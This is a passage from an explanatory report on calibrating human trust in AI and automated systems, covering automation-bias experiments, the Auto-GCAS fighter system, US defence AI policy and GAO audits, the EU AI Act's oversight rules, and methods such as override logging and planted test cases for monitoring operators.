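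Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, based on quiz answers, experience with programming and AI applications, and how much the person had heard about AI. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answers in about 20 per cent of rounds with AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn describe this pattern as slight algorithm aversion at the lowest scores, automation bias in the middle and more appropriate reliance at the top. They compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

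The rates alone do not justify those labels, because a changed answer counts the same whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one, and the most knowledgeable people changed their answers even less often than the supposedly averse ones. There is better evidence from participants who had done poorly in practice, among whom the share of changes that were improvements rose with background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. However, few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

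The experiment measured people's existing knowledge, so it cannot show that a course would have the same effect. It still gives reason to worry about a half-day introduction to AI that leaves operators confident and ends before they have seen the system fail.

Participants with above-average trust in AI followed the algorithm described as extensively tested more often than the one described as still in testing. The description had less effect on those with less trust. Publishing test results may therefore do little to persuade the operators who most doubt a good system.

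### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. All West Point cadets receive military training and some teaching on AI and how to work with it, but the researchers did not test a particular course or measure anyone before and after training.

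| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Rounds counted as following wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 8% | 18% |

The estimates in the last row adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. They are higher than the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent because those figures seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the comparison group.

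Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from over-reliance did not reduce their reluctance to follow correct advice. This is doubtful given the counts. The analysis of the cadets covers 516 rounds, and the AI would have been right in about 258 of them. They count 229 of those as rejections, which is hard to explain unless most were rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. The two groups' similar rates are therefore weak evidence about under-reliance.

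The comparison also cannot show that training caused the difference in over-reliance. People became more used to AI tools in the three years between the surveys, and the cadets may have taken a military task more seriously. The evidence therefore does not fully support the headline of Defense One's article, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). In the article, Horowitz said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

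Other soldiers may trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare*, a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system, found strong algorithm aversion, especially when collateral damage would be high (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Explanations reduced this aversion. Some participants may have been reluctant to kill bystanders rather than distrustful of the software. But if they distrusted it without good reason, a course that warned only about automation bias could make them worse at using it.

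### Practising on failures

General warnings did little to reduce automation bias in Skitka's cockpit experiments, but seeing a system fail seems to work better. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, which fits the 1993 monitoring experiment.

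Those people encountered the failures while doing the task, so the results do not show how long the benefit of practising beforehand would last. An operator who saw ten failures in training and none in the next six months may well stop checking, which is a reason to repeat the practice.

Some direct evidence supports training on realistic scenarios. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which people supervised four uncrewed aircraft with software that identified targets. In one condition, the software on one aircraft was right only 70 per cent of the time, while the other three made no errors. People who were kept informed of each aircraft's performance checked the faulty one most, but they also checked the three perfect ones more often than people did when all four were perfect. The faulty aircraft had reduced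 people's trust in the others, which de Visser and colleagues call a system-wide trust effect. Combining performance feedback with scenario-based training produced the best checking rates and response times.

A training set needs more failures than normal work, or trainees will hardly see any. If one in 20 of the image classifier's boxes is false, a trainee who reviews 40 boxes will see about two false ones. An instructor could increase the number of false boxes to ten, but the trainee might then expect a quarter of all boxes to be false. To avoid this, the instructor should state the true rate and end with a set that has the normal error rate. Trainees should also see their own mistakes on the same cases, because people who watch an algorithm fail often abandon it even when they do worse themselves.

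Feedback should cover the operator's reliance as well as the system's accuracy. In the earlier 200-image example, an instructor could show Operator A the 14 right answers she gave up and Operator B the 24 corrections he rejected. She might discover that she defers to the classifier whenever it outlines an object neatly, and he might discover that he ignores it in haze, where it is more accurate than he is. A single lecture on trusting AI appropriately would leave both operators to guess whether they rely on the classifier too much or too little.

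Crews also need to practise together. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes research in which flight crews with automated prompts talked less before deciding and followed wrong prompts more often than crews with only a paper checklist. An exercise could require one person to state the evidence against the system's advice before the crew acts. Before 2003, Patriot crews trained in rote drills and had little practice of this kind.

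Some training should teach operators not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's correction would make a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch, but an operator who had learned only to question automation would wrongly take the stick.

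### Skills that fade

Operators may lose skills they no longer use, and the combined results of person and system can hide this. Suppose a classifier finds 90 of 100 vehicles in an image and an analyst, working alone, finds 85. If their misses are unrelated and he still searches the whole image, together they find about 98.5 on average. After a year, he finds only 75 alone, but together they still find about 97.5, so managers notice almost no change. If the classifier then stops working, he misses 25 vehicles instead of 15.

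The workplace and laboratory evidence of skill loss described earlier is suggestive but indirect. The METR developers who avoided working without AI may have found unaided work tedious rather than difficult. In the dengue experiment, people's first answers drifted, which shows that advice can quickly change unaided judgment, but picking up a system's bias is different from losing a skill.

A direct test would measure how well the same people work alone before the system arrives and again after months of routine use. It should also include colleagues who have not used the system, since people's performance changes for other reasons. The tests have to be fairly large. With 100 images each time, one analyst's drop from 85 correct answers to 75 could be chance, but the same average drop among ten analysts would be hard to explain by chance.

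Regular sessions without the system give operators practice and provide the results for this comparison. The number of sessions worth running depends on what happens when the system fails. An image analyst whose link to the classifier can be jammed needs to stay good at searching alone. A fraud reviewer could probably wait an hour for the scoring system to come back, but she still needs enough skill to recognise a wrong flag.

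### Introducing a system in stages

People can learn some things only once the system is in use, and introducing it gradually limits the damage while they learn. A bank could first run its fraud system for a month without showing reviewers the flags, to measure the system's error rate on the bank's own payments. It could then show flags on small payments only, and add large payments once reviewers have shown in two-step tests that they can tell right flags from wrong ones.

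Time alone is a poor reason to move to the next stage. De Visser and colleagues report that trust grew with experience in their early research on people working with uncrewed vehicles, even though the robot made many mistakes. If the bank waited until reviewers said they were comfortable, it might be measuring how used they had become to the errors.

Starting with easy cases can also backfire, since people who first see a system perform well tend to over-rely on it later. A bank that begins with simple payments should therefore show reviewers some of the system's failures on difficult payments during training, even though the reviewers will not handle difficult ones for months.

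The level of trust an operator needs before relying on a system can change as well. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They discuss how changes in conditions affect both trust and the threshold at which people act on it. For example, a pilot might let the aircraft fly itself at high altitude but take over near the ground, while trusting it equally in both situations. An organisation that saw only the takeovers could mistake them for a loss of trust.

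### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is one of the best-studied cases of operators coming to trust an automated system. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, cites Air Force figures attributing 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground. These crashes often happen because the pilot is disoriented or has fainted from the force of a turn.

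Earlier collision avoidance systems only sounded a warning. They gave false alarms, and an unconscious pilot could not respond to them. An automatic system can act when the pilot is unconscious, but pilots did not want a computer interfering with their flying during a mission. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) write in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that pilots' acceptance had been a continuing concern. Pilots can switch the system off, so it can save lives only if they accept it enough to leave it on.

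The designers therefore ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. This ranking can prevent more crashes overall. If a system prevented every crash when switched on, but annoyed a fifth of pilots into switching it off, it would prevent about 80 per cent of crashes, assuming those pilots are at average risk. A version that intervenes less readily but stays on in every aircraft might prevent 98 per cent.

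To find out when pilots would consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards the ground and pull up at their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers worked with time instead of height above the ground, which previous designs had used. They looked for the moment after which pilots would no longer object to an automatic pull-up, and for the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. The gap between the two is the "nuisance budget", the time in which the system can act without annoying the pilot or letting the aircraft hit the ground.

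Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, which they had seen in test flights, and its manoeuvre, which resembled what they would have done. Two arrowheads on the display move together as a pull-up approaches, so the pilots could anticipate it. These were experimental test pilots with long experience of the system, and squadron pilots who first heard about it in a briefing may have been harder to convince.

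Research continued after the system entered service. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) describes the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots. A presentation for the National Academies reports that the research sampled about 500 F-16 pilots and 70 F-22 pilots between 2015 and 2018, and that engineers used the results to improve the system. Asking pilots about their trust therefore also helped find faults.

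The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in ground collisions that November and December. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because the two pages date from different times. In one case, a student pilot in Arizona fainted during a hard turn and would very likely have died if the system had not started the recovery before he came round.

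Such rescues are good evidence that the system works and probably help persuade other pilots. They do not show how often it activates unnecessarily or how many pilots turn it off, and they do not rule out over-trust. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them might fly more aggressively, and might use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. The system would then have to work in situations its designers had assumed pilots would avoid.

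Part of the success may also be hard to copy in fraud review. An F-16 pilot only has to decide whether to leave the system on, and a mistaken pull-up usually wastes a few seconds, while the fraud reviewer has to judge every flag. Fewer false alarms would make her more willing to read the flags, but she would still need to work out which ones were right.

### Measuring trust during a dogfight

Pilots have to monitor an AI more actively when it flies the aircraft in combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, studied this in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019 and used dogfights as its test. On flights in L-29 training jets, cockpit sensors recorded pilots' physical responses for clues to whether they trusted the AI (DARPA, 2023).

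In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots fly nine live combat scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled the aircraft while the pilot managed the mission and monitored the agent. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and their workload, and compared these measures with conventional trust ratings.

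The measures could not yet separate appropriate trust from too much or too little. A pilot who never disengages the agent may be complacent or may have a very good agent. To tell which, researchers also need to record how well the agent is flying when they measure trust. The same ambiguity affects later dogfights in which AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. That is encouraging about the AI, but it does not show whether the pilots would have used the switch in time.

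*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a newer experiment that measured pilots' attention and tested a system that helped them divide it between monitoring the autonomy and doing other tasks. With the system, pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. However, the autonomous agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated, so the experiment cannot show that the increased trust matched what a real agent could do.

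### Why one failure outweighs one success

Trust usually falls further after a failure than it rises after a success, as it did in the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues. A perfectly rational operator would show the same pattern with a good system, so the larger drop is not necessarily an overreaction.

Suppose an operator estimates a system's accuracy, p, as the share of n cases it has got right. The next case changes the estimate as follows:

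after a success: p rises by (1 − p)/(n + 1)

after a failure: p falls by p/(n + 1)

If the system has been right in 18 of 20 cases, p is 90 per cent. Another success raises p by about half a point, and a failure lowers it by 4.3 points. The failure moves p nine times as far because failures are nine times as rare, so the gains and losses balance over many cases. At 50 per cent accuracy, a success and a failure would move p by equal amounts.

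A failure also lowers the estimate less when it follows more cases. After 180 successes in 200 cases, it lowers the estimate by only 0.4 points, about a tenth of what it would after 20 cases. A failure in the first week can therefore do lasting damage to trust, particularly if people stop using the system and never see its later successes. Showing operators the results of the trial month would give them a longer record to weigh against an early mistake.

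This calculation assumes that all cases are alike. If the classifier fails in its first snowfall, the analyst should lower his trust by much more than the formula implies, but only for snow. People often spread the loss of trust too widely, as they did with the three faultless aircraft. Their trust also depends on things other than the system's record, such as whether its wrong advice led them to answer wrongly themselves.

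### Restoring trust after a failure

De Visser and colleagues distinguish repairing trust that is too low from dampening trust that is too high. Before doing either, an organisation needs to compare what operators now expect of the system with what the system can do. The size of the fall in trust is not enough to show whether trust is now too low or too high, because operators may have trusted the system too much before the failure.

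An apology makes most sense when people have done something wrong. If a supplier changed the fraud model without telling the bank, a reviewer has some reason to trust the supplier again if it admits this and commits to announcing the next update. An apology that the software displays after every error doesn't help her decide whether to trust it, because the message appears whether or not the next flag will be right.

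An explanation can help if it identifies where the fault applies. For example, a reviewer who learns that the model has not seen payments from a new app can distrust its flags on those payments and keep using the others. Someone should test the explanation on other payments from the app before passing it on, because a plausible but mistaken explanation could restore the reviewer's trust in the flags that are still wrong.

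When a technical fault caused the failure, operators need evidence that the repair worked, and the rarer the fault, the more evidence they need. If the classifier had been failing on 30 per cent of snowy images, 20 correct results in a row would be convincing, because an unrepaired classifier would achieve that less than once in 1,000 attempts. If it had been failing on 1 per cent, an unrepaired classifier would pass the same test about 82 per cent of the time. It would take about 300 correct results in a row to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Showing the analysts a dozen well-chosen images might restore their trust long before anyone knew whether the rare fault had been fixed.

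Sometimes an operator's trust should stay lower after a failure. Suppose an analyst expected 95 per cent of the classifier's boxes to be right in haze, where the true figure is 60. After a false box nearly causes a strike on a farmer's truck, he expects 65 per cent and starts checking every hazy image. His commander may see slower work and lower trust survey scores, and ask the supplier to restore his trust. The supplier should instead improve the classifier's performance in haze, and the analyst should keep checking until it does.

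## Rules, responsibilities and monitoring after deployment

An analyst can keep checking every hazy image only if his commander gives him the time. Governments have written rules to keep people like him in charge of automated systems, but an organisation can follow such rules without finding out whether those people catch errors. To find out, it has to monitor the operators and the system together once the system is in use.

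### Human judgment over American weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In an October 2026 interview with Military Times, Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology still described this phrase as the department's term.

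The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. American diplomats said at United Nations talks in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding when and where to use a weapon that then selects its own targets. The directive is more specific about design, requiring that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off by clear procedures. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown needed such status information, as he did not know that his batteries were in automatic mode.

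Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend a base or ship against a sudden or massed attack under an operator's supervision are exempt from this extra review, and the exemption seems to cover Patriot's automatic mode.

The directive covers only weapons. It does not cover software that ranks targets for a person to approve, or a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report, even though the Chinese ship case shows that such a report can start an armed operation. For these uses, the department has only general principles. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* summarises them as a commitment that AI will support personnel and that military leaders will remain responsible for decisions.

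### Trust as a policy goal

The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. In May 2021, a memorandum added six tenets for putting them into practice, including "warfighter trust". This tenet calls for training, and for testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and user feedback. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. The plan's goal for operators is "justified confidence", which is close to calibrated trust.

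Elsewhere the Department of Defense treats trust as something to increase. The plan's vision, according to a copy in a public database of strategies, is "Trust in DoD AI", and the plan presents responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption. Johnson (2025), the department's head of responsible AI, used the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First" in a presentation. He said responsible AI ensures that a system does what it should, does nothing it shouldn't, and has the trust of warfighters. That order makes sense if testers establish the first two before anyone works on the third, because soldiers who trust a system before then will rely on it too much.

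### The 2026 strategy and the case for speed

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force. It sets new deadlines for development and directs the department to measure how new AI affects missions. It also redefines responsible AI to include using models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use.

Hegseth gave his reasons in a speech that month, quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. He expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and believes the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument, because when a useful system spends two years in committees, the whole organisation is under-relying on it, and soldiers may die for lack of it.

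The department has widened access to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that 1.5 million of its roughly 3.5 million personnel, about 43 per cent, were using AI by June. This figure does not measure whether they rely on the tools appropriately.

Organisations that field a system earlier usually know less about it at the start, so more of their evidence has to come from use. A strategy of speed therefore makes monitoring more important. Monitoring need not cause much delay, because most of the work comes after the system has reached its operators.

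### What the auditors found

*Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 14 October 2026, reviews the department's progress. Between June and August 2025, the GAO surveyed ten of the department's components, such as military services and defence agencies, and asked each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports most of their answers.

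| Question about the project | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Will its outputs have continuous monitoring after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of its requirements match the six tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Has the component taken any step to apply the governance tenet? | 10 yes |
| Has it set up an oversight body, or started to? | 9 yes |

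The six offices that found risks had presumably looked for them, as a good project team does. The four that found none may have had safe or very new projects, or may not have looked. The three "don't know" answers on monitoring are more worrying. Some projects were at an early stage, but a team that designs its software without planning for monitoring may later find that the software does not record the data needed for it.

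As GAO cautioned, ten projects cannot show how common these problems are. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. The survey also ended about five months before the new strategy, so it does not measure the strategy's effects.

The review's findings on staff and progress are firmer, because they come from the department's own records and officials. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The division that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its organisers were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components said that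 during this gap they ran into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

The tenets' weak status may explain some of this. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR (in a story carried by KJZZ) that they come from a memorandum and are "not a department instruction". Another possible cause is the reorganisation of August 2025, when the department moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* notes that some analysts feared a loss of focus and new bureaucratic barriers. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has let it work much faster. Mapes and the analysts could both be right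 if the office now delivers tools faster and oversees them less.

GAO recommended a charter for the council, with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ, though it had had only eight days. Three Democratic senators had written on 21 September that the department seemed to be putting adoption ahead of governance. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, had complained in 2025 of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

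### British and NATO practice

Britain also spreads the work across its defence organisation. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes the governance, risk management, training and lines of accountability the ministry is putting in place. Under ministry policy from November 2024, each main part of defence has a named senior officer for responsible AI. American components have responsible AI leads too, so the two structures differ less than their names suggest. The ministry is describing its own work, whereas GAO is an outside auditor, so the absence of embarrassing numbers in the British report is weak evidence of better practice.

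NATO's members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage a system that misbehaves. NATO leaves each member to apply the principles to its own forces.

### What European law asks of companies

For companies, the most detailed rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of "automation bias".

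Article 14 of the EU AI Act names a psychological error, over-reliance on a system's output, which few laws do. But in cockpit experiments with students and pilots, making people aware of this error did little to prevent it. Article 14 also leaves out under-reliance, although a lender's employee who habitually rejects sound recommendations can harm applicants as badly as one who accepts faulty ones.

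Other articles put duties on the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These duties could help an overloaded operator more than the clause on automation bias, because they fall on the employer, who controls the workload.

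These duties probably don't apply to the fraud reviewer's system. The act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so her bank would owe the duties for its loan software but not for its payment flags. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exclusion would no longer apply to the analyst's image classifier if a police force adopted it.

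According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has given companies more time to prepare for Article 14. It moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Blame without control

A duty of human oversight may mainly determine who takes the blame when a system fails. Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", a term from her study of accidents in which the public blamed a person who had little control over an automated system. One was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A control panel light showed that the system had ordered a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the reactor was losing coolant.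 The operators took much of the blame, although the panel's designers had given them no direct way to see the valve's position.

In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher in information and public policy at the University of Michigan, extended the objection after examining 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. For example, adding a human reviewer might allow a bank to defend an error-prone system that it otherwise could not.

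Defenders can reply that removing the duty would take away the operator's best argument for more time and better information, without giving her more control. They can also point out that the European act places its obligations and fines on the companies that supply and use a system, not on the employee who operates it. That answers part of the objection, but an employer can still dismiss the employee, and a military board can still recommend a reprimand, as one did after the F/A-18 shootdown.

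Much of this dispute depends on whether a careful operator, with the time and information the job allows, catches the system's errors, which an organisation can measure. If reviewers catch 80 per cent, the oversight is real, but at 10 per cent it is a crumple zone, whatever the law calls it, and whoever set the caseload is responsible for the errors they miss. Green similarly wants agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

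### Logging advice, decisions and outcomes

Monitoring starts with a record of each case. The software should store the advice and any confidence score it showed, the model version, the conditions, the operator's decision, how long the decision took and whether the operator opened the evidence. Someone has to add the outcome afterwards, sometimes months later.

Outcomes are the hardest part to collect, and those the bank learns of without investigating are a biased sample that includes too few of the fraudulent payments that were released. The bank can correct for this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of finished cases, including cases where the reviewer and the system agreed. The sample needs to be fairly large, because if the bank investigates 200 released payments and finds no fraud, the true fraud rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent.

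The record also has to reach people who can use it. In April 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies require officials to systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. The agencies' policies did not yet require this.

### Overrides by condition

An override is a decision against the system's advice. The overall override rate is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show the conditions in which overrides happen. Suppose the analyst reviews 1,000 boxes a month from the classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in haze. The overall rate would not show whether the analyst overrides the classifier more often in haze, where it is more often wrong.

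| | Overrides in clear weather | Overrides in haze | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30 of 500 (6%) | 170 of 500 (34%) | 20% |
| April | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20% |
| May | 12 of 200 (6%) | 272 of 800 (34%) | 28% |

The overall rate was the same in March and April, but by April the analyst had stopped distinguishing haze from clear air. The test results let us estimate the minimum number of errors he made without knowing whether any particular box was correct. About 25 of April's 500 clear-weather boxes were false, and he rejected 100, so he threw out at least 75 correct ones. About 200 of the hazy boxes were false, and he rejected only 100, so he let at least 100 false ones through. The jump in the overall rate in May might alarm his commander, but it happened only because there was more haze, and the analyst was behaving exactly as he did in March.

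These rates also vary by chance. If the underlying rate is steady at 20 per cent, the monthly figure will usually fall between about 17.5 and 22.5 per cent with 1,000 boxes, and between about 9 and 31 per cent with 50. A small unit should therefore combine several months of data before it reacts.

### Planting known errors

When an organisation learns outcomes late or never, it can add cases with known answers to ordinary work and see how operators respond. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the weapon was a test.

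Suppose the image analysts' unit plants 50 false boxes over a quarter and the analysts catch 40. The catch rate is 80 per cent, but 50 cases leave a good deal of uncertainty. A standard way to express it is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.80 and n = 50, this gives about 67 to 89 per cent. If the classifier makes 200 real errors in the same quarter, and they are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the best estimate is that 40 get through, with a plausible range of 22 to 66. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 planted errors.

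The formula allows only for chance, so it cannot correct for planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones. This problem is likely because people who invent errors tend to invent obvious ones. The system's own past mistakes are better to plant than invented ones. The unit should also report results for easy and hard cases separately. If 25 of the 50 planted errors were boxes around bare rock and the analysts caught them all, they caught only 15 of the 25 that resembled real vehicles, or 60 per cent.

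An analyst who rejected every box would score 100 per cent on a test with only wrong advice. The unit therefore also needs to plant correct boxes, especially ones that look doubtful, and count how many he rejects. The bank's reviewers, by contrast, already see plenty of wrong advice, because eleven in twelve of its flags are false. The bank mostly needs to plant old frauds, some with a flag and some without.

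### What planting costs, and where it is dangerous

Reviewing 50 planted cases at four minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, about two-fifths of one reviewer's shift, while real cases wait. Someone also has to prepare the planted cases and keep them out of the organisation's statistics and the training data for future models.

Planting errors to measure how well operators catch them also changes how operators behave. If one case in 200 contains a real error and the organisation plants an error in one of every 100 cases, operators meet errors three times as often and will probably watch more closely. The extra attention is a benefit, and is partly the purpose of planting errors for airport screeners. But the measured detection rate then applies to work with planted errors, and may fall if the planting stops.

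Staff may also see planted cases as a trap. An employer can reduce resentment by announcing the programme in advance, without giving the dates, and by using the results to adjust workload and training. Five planted cases per person are too few to rank individuals, because someone who normally catches 80 per cent will miss two or more of the five about a quarter of the time.

Planting errors to test operators is unsafe wherever an operator's response takes effect before anyone can stop it. A false track on a live air-defence screen would recreate the conditions that killed the F/A-18 pilot, and a false engine warning in flight could lead a pilot to shut down a working engine. These tests belong in a simulator, or on recorded data with no connection to the weapon or the engine. An operator who has seen many live drills may also mistake a real attack for another test.

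In office work, the danger is usually that a planted case affects real work. A bank should use copies of closed cases, so that no reviewer can block a real customer's payment, and the software should cancel the reviewer's decision as soon as it is made. An intelligence unit needs to keep planted material even more strictly separate, because a planted falsehood in a report sent to other units could do the same damage as the chatbot's mistake about the ship.

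### After an update, and when the numbers get worse

Rerunning the organisation's fixed test cases on each new version shows how the system has changed, but not whether operators have noticed. After an update, the planted errors should be ones the new version makes, because operators may have learned to look for faults that no longer exist. The organisation should log overrides separately for each version and, for the first few weeks, investigate a larger random sample than usual. Running a few dozen fixed cases every night can also reveal changes the supplier didn't announce.

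These measurements are of little use unless somebody has the authority to act on them, and the Pentagon's idle council shows how easily that responsibility lapses. The organisation should name the person who can reduce the caseload or suspend the system, and decide which results would require action before any arrive. For example, the unit could cut the analysts' caseload if they catch 33 or fewer of 50 planted errors. If their true catch rate were still 80 per cent, chance alone would trigger a cut less than 2 per cent of the time. If it had fallen to 60 per cent, the rule would trigger a cut about 84 per cent of the time.
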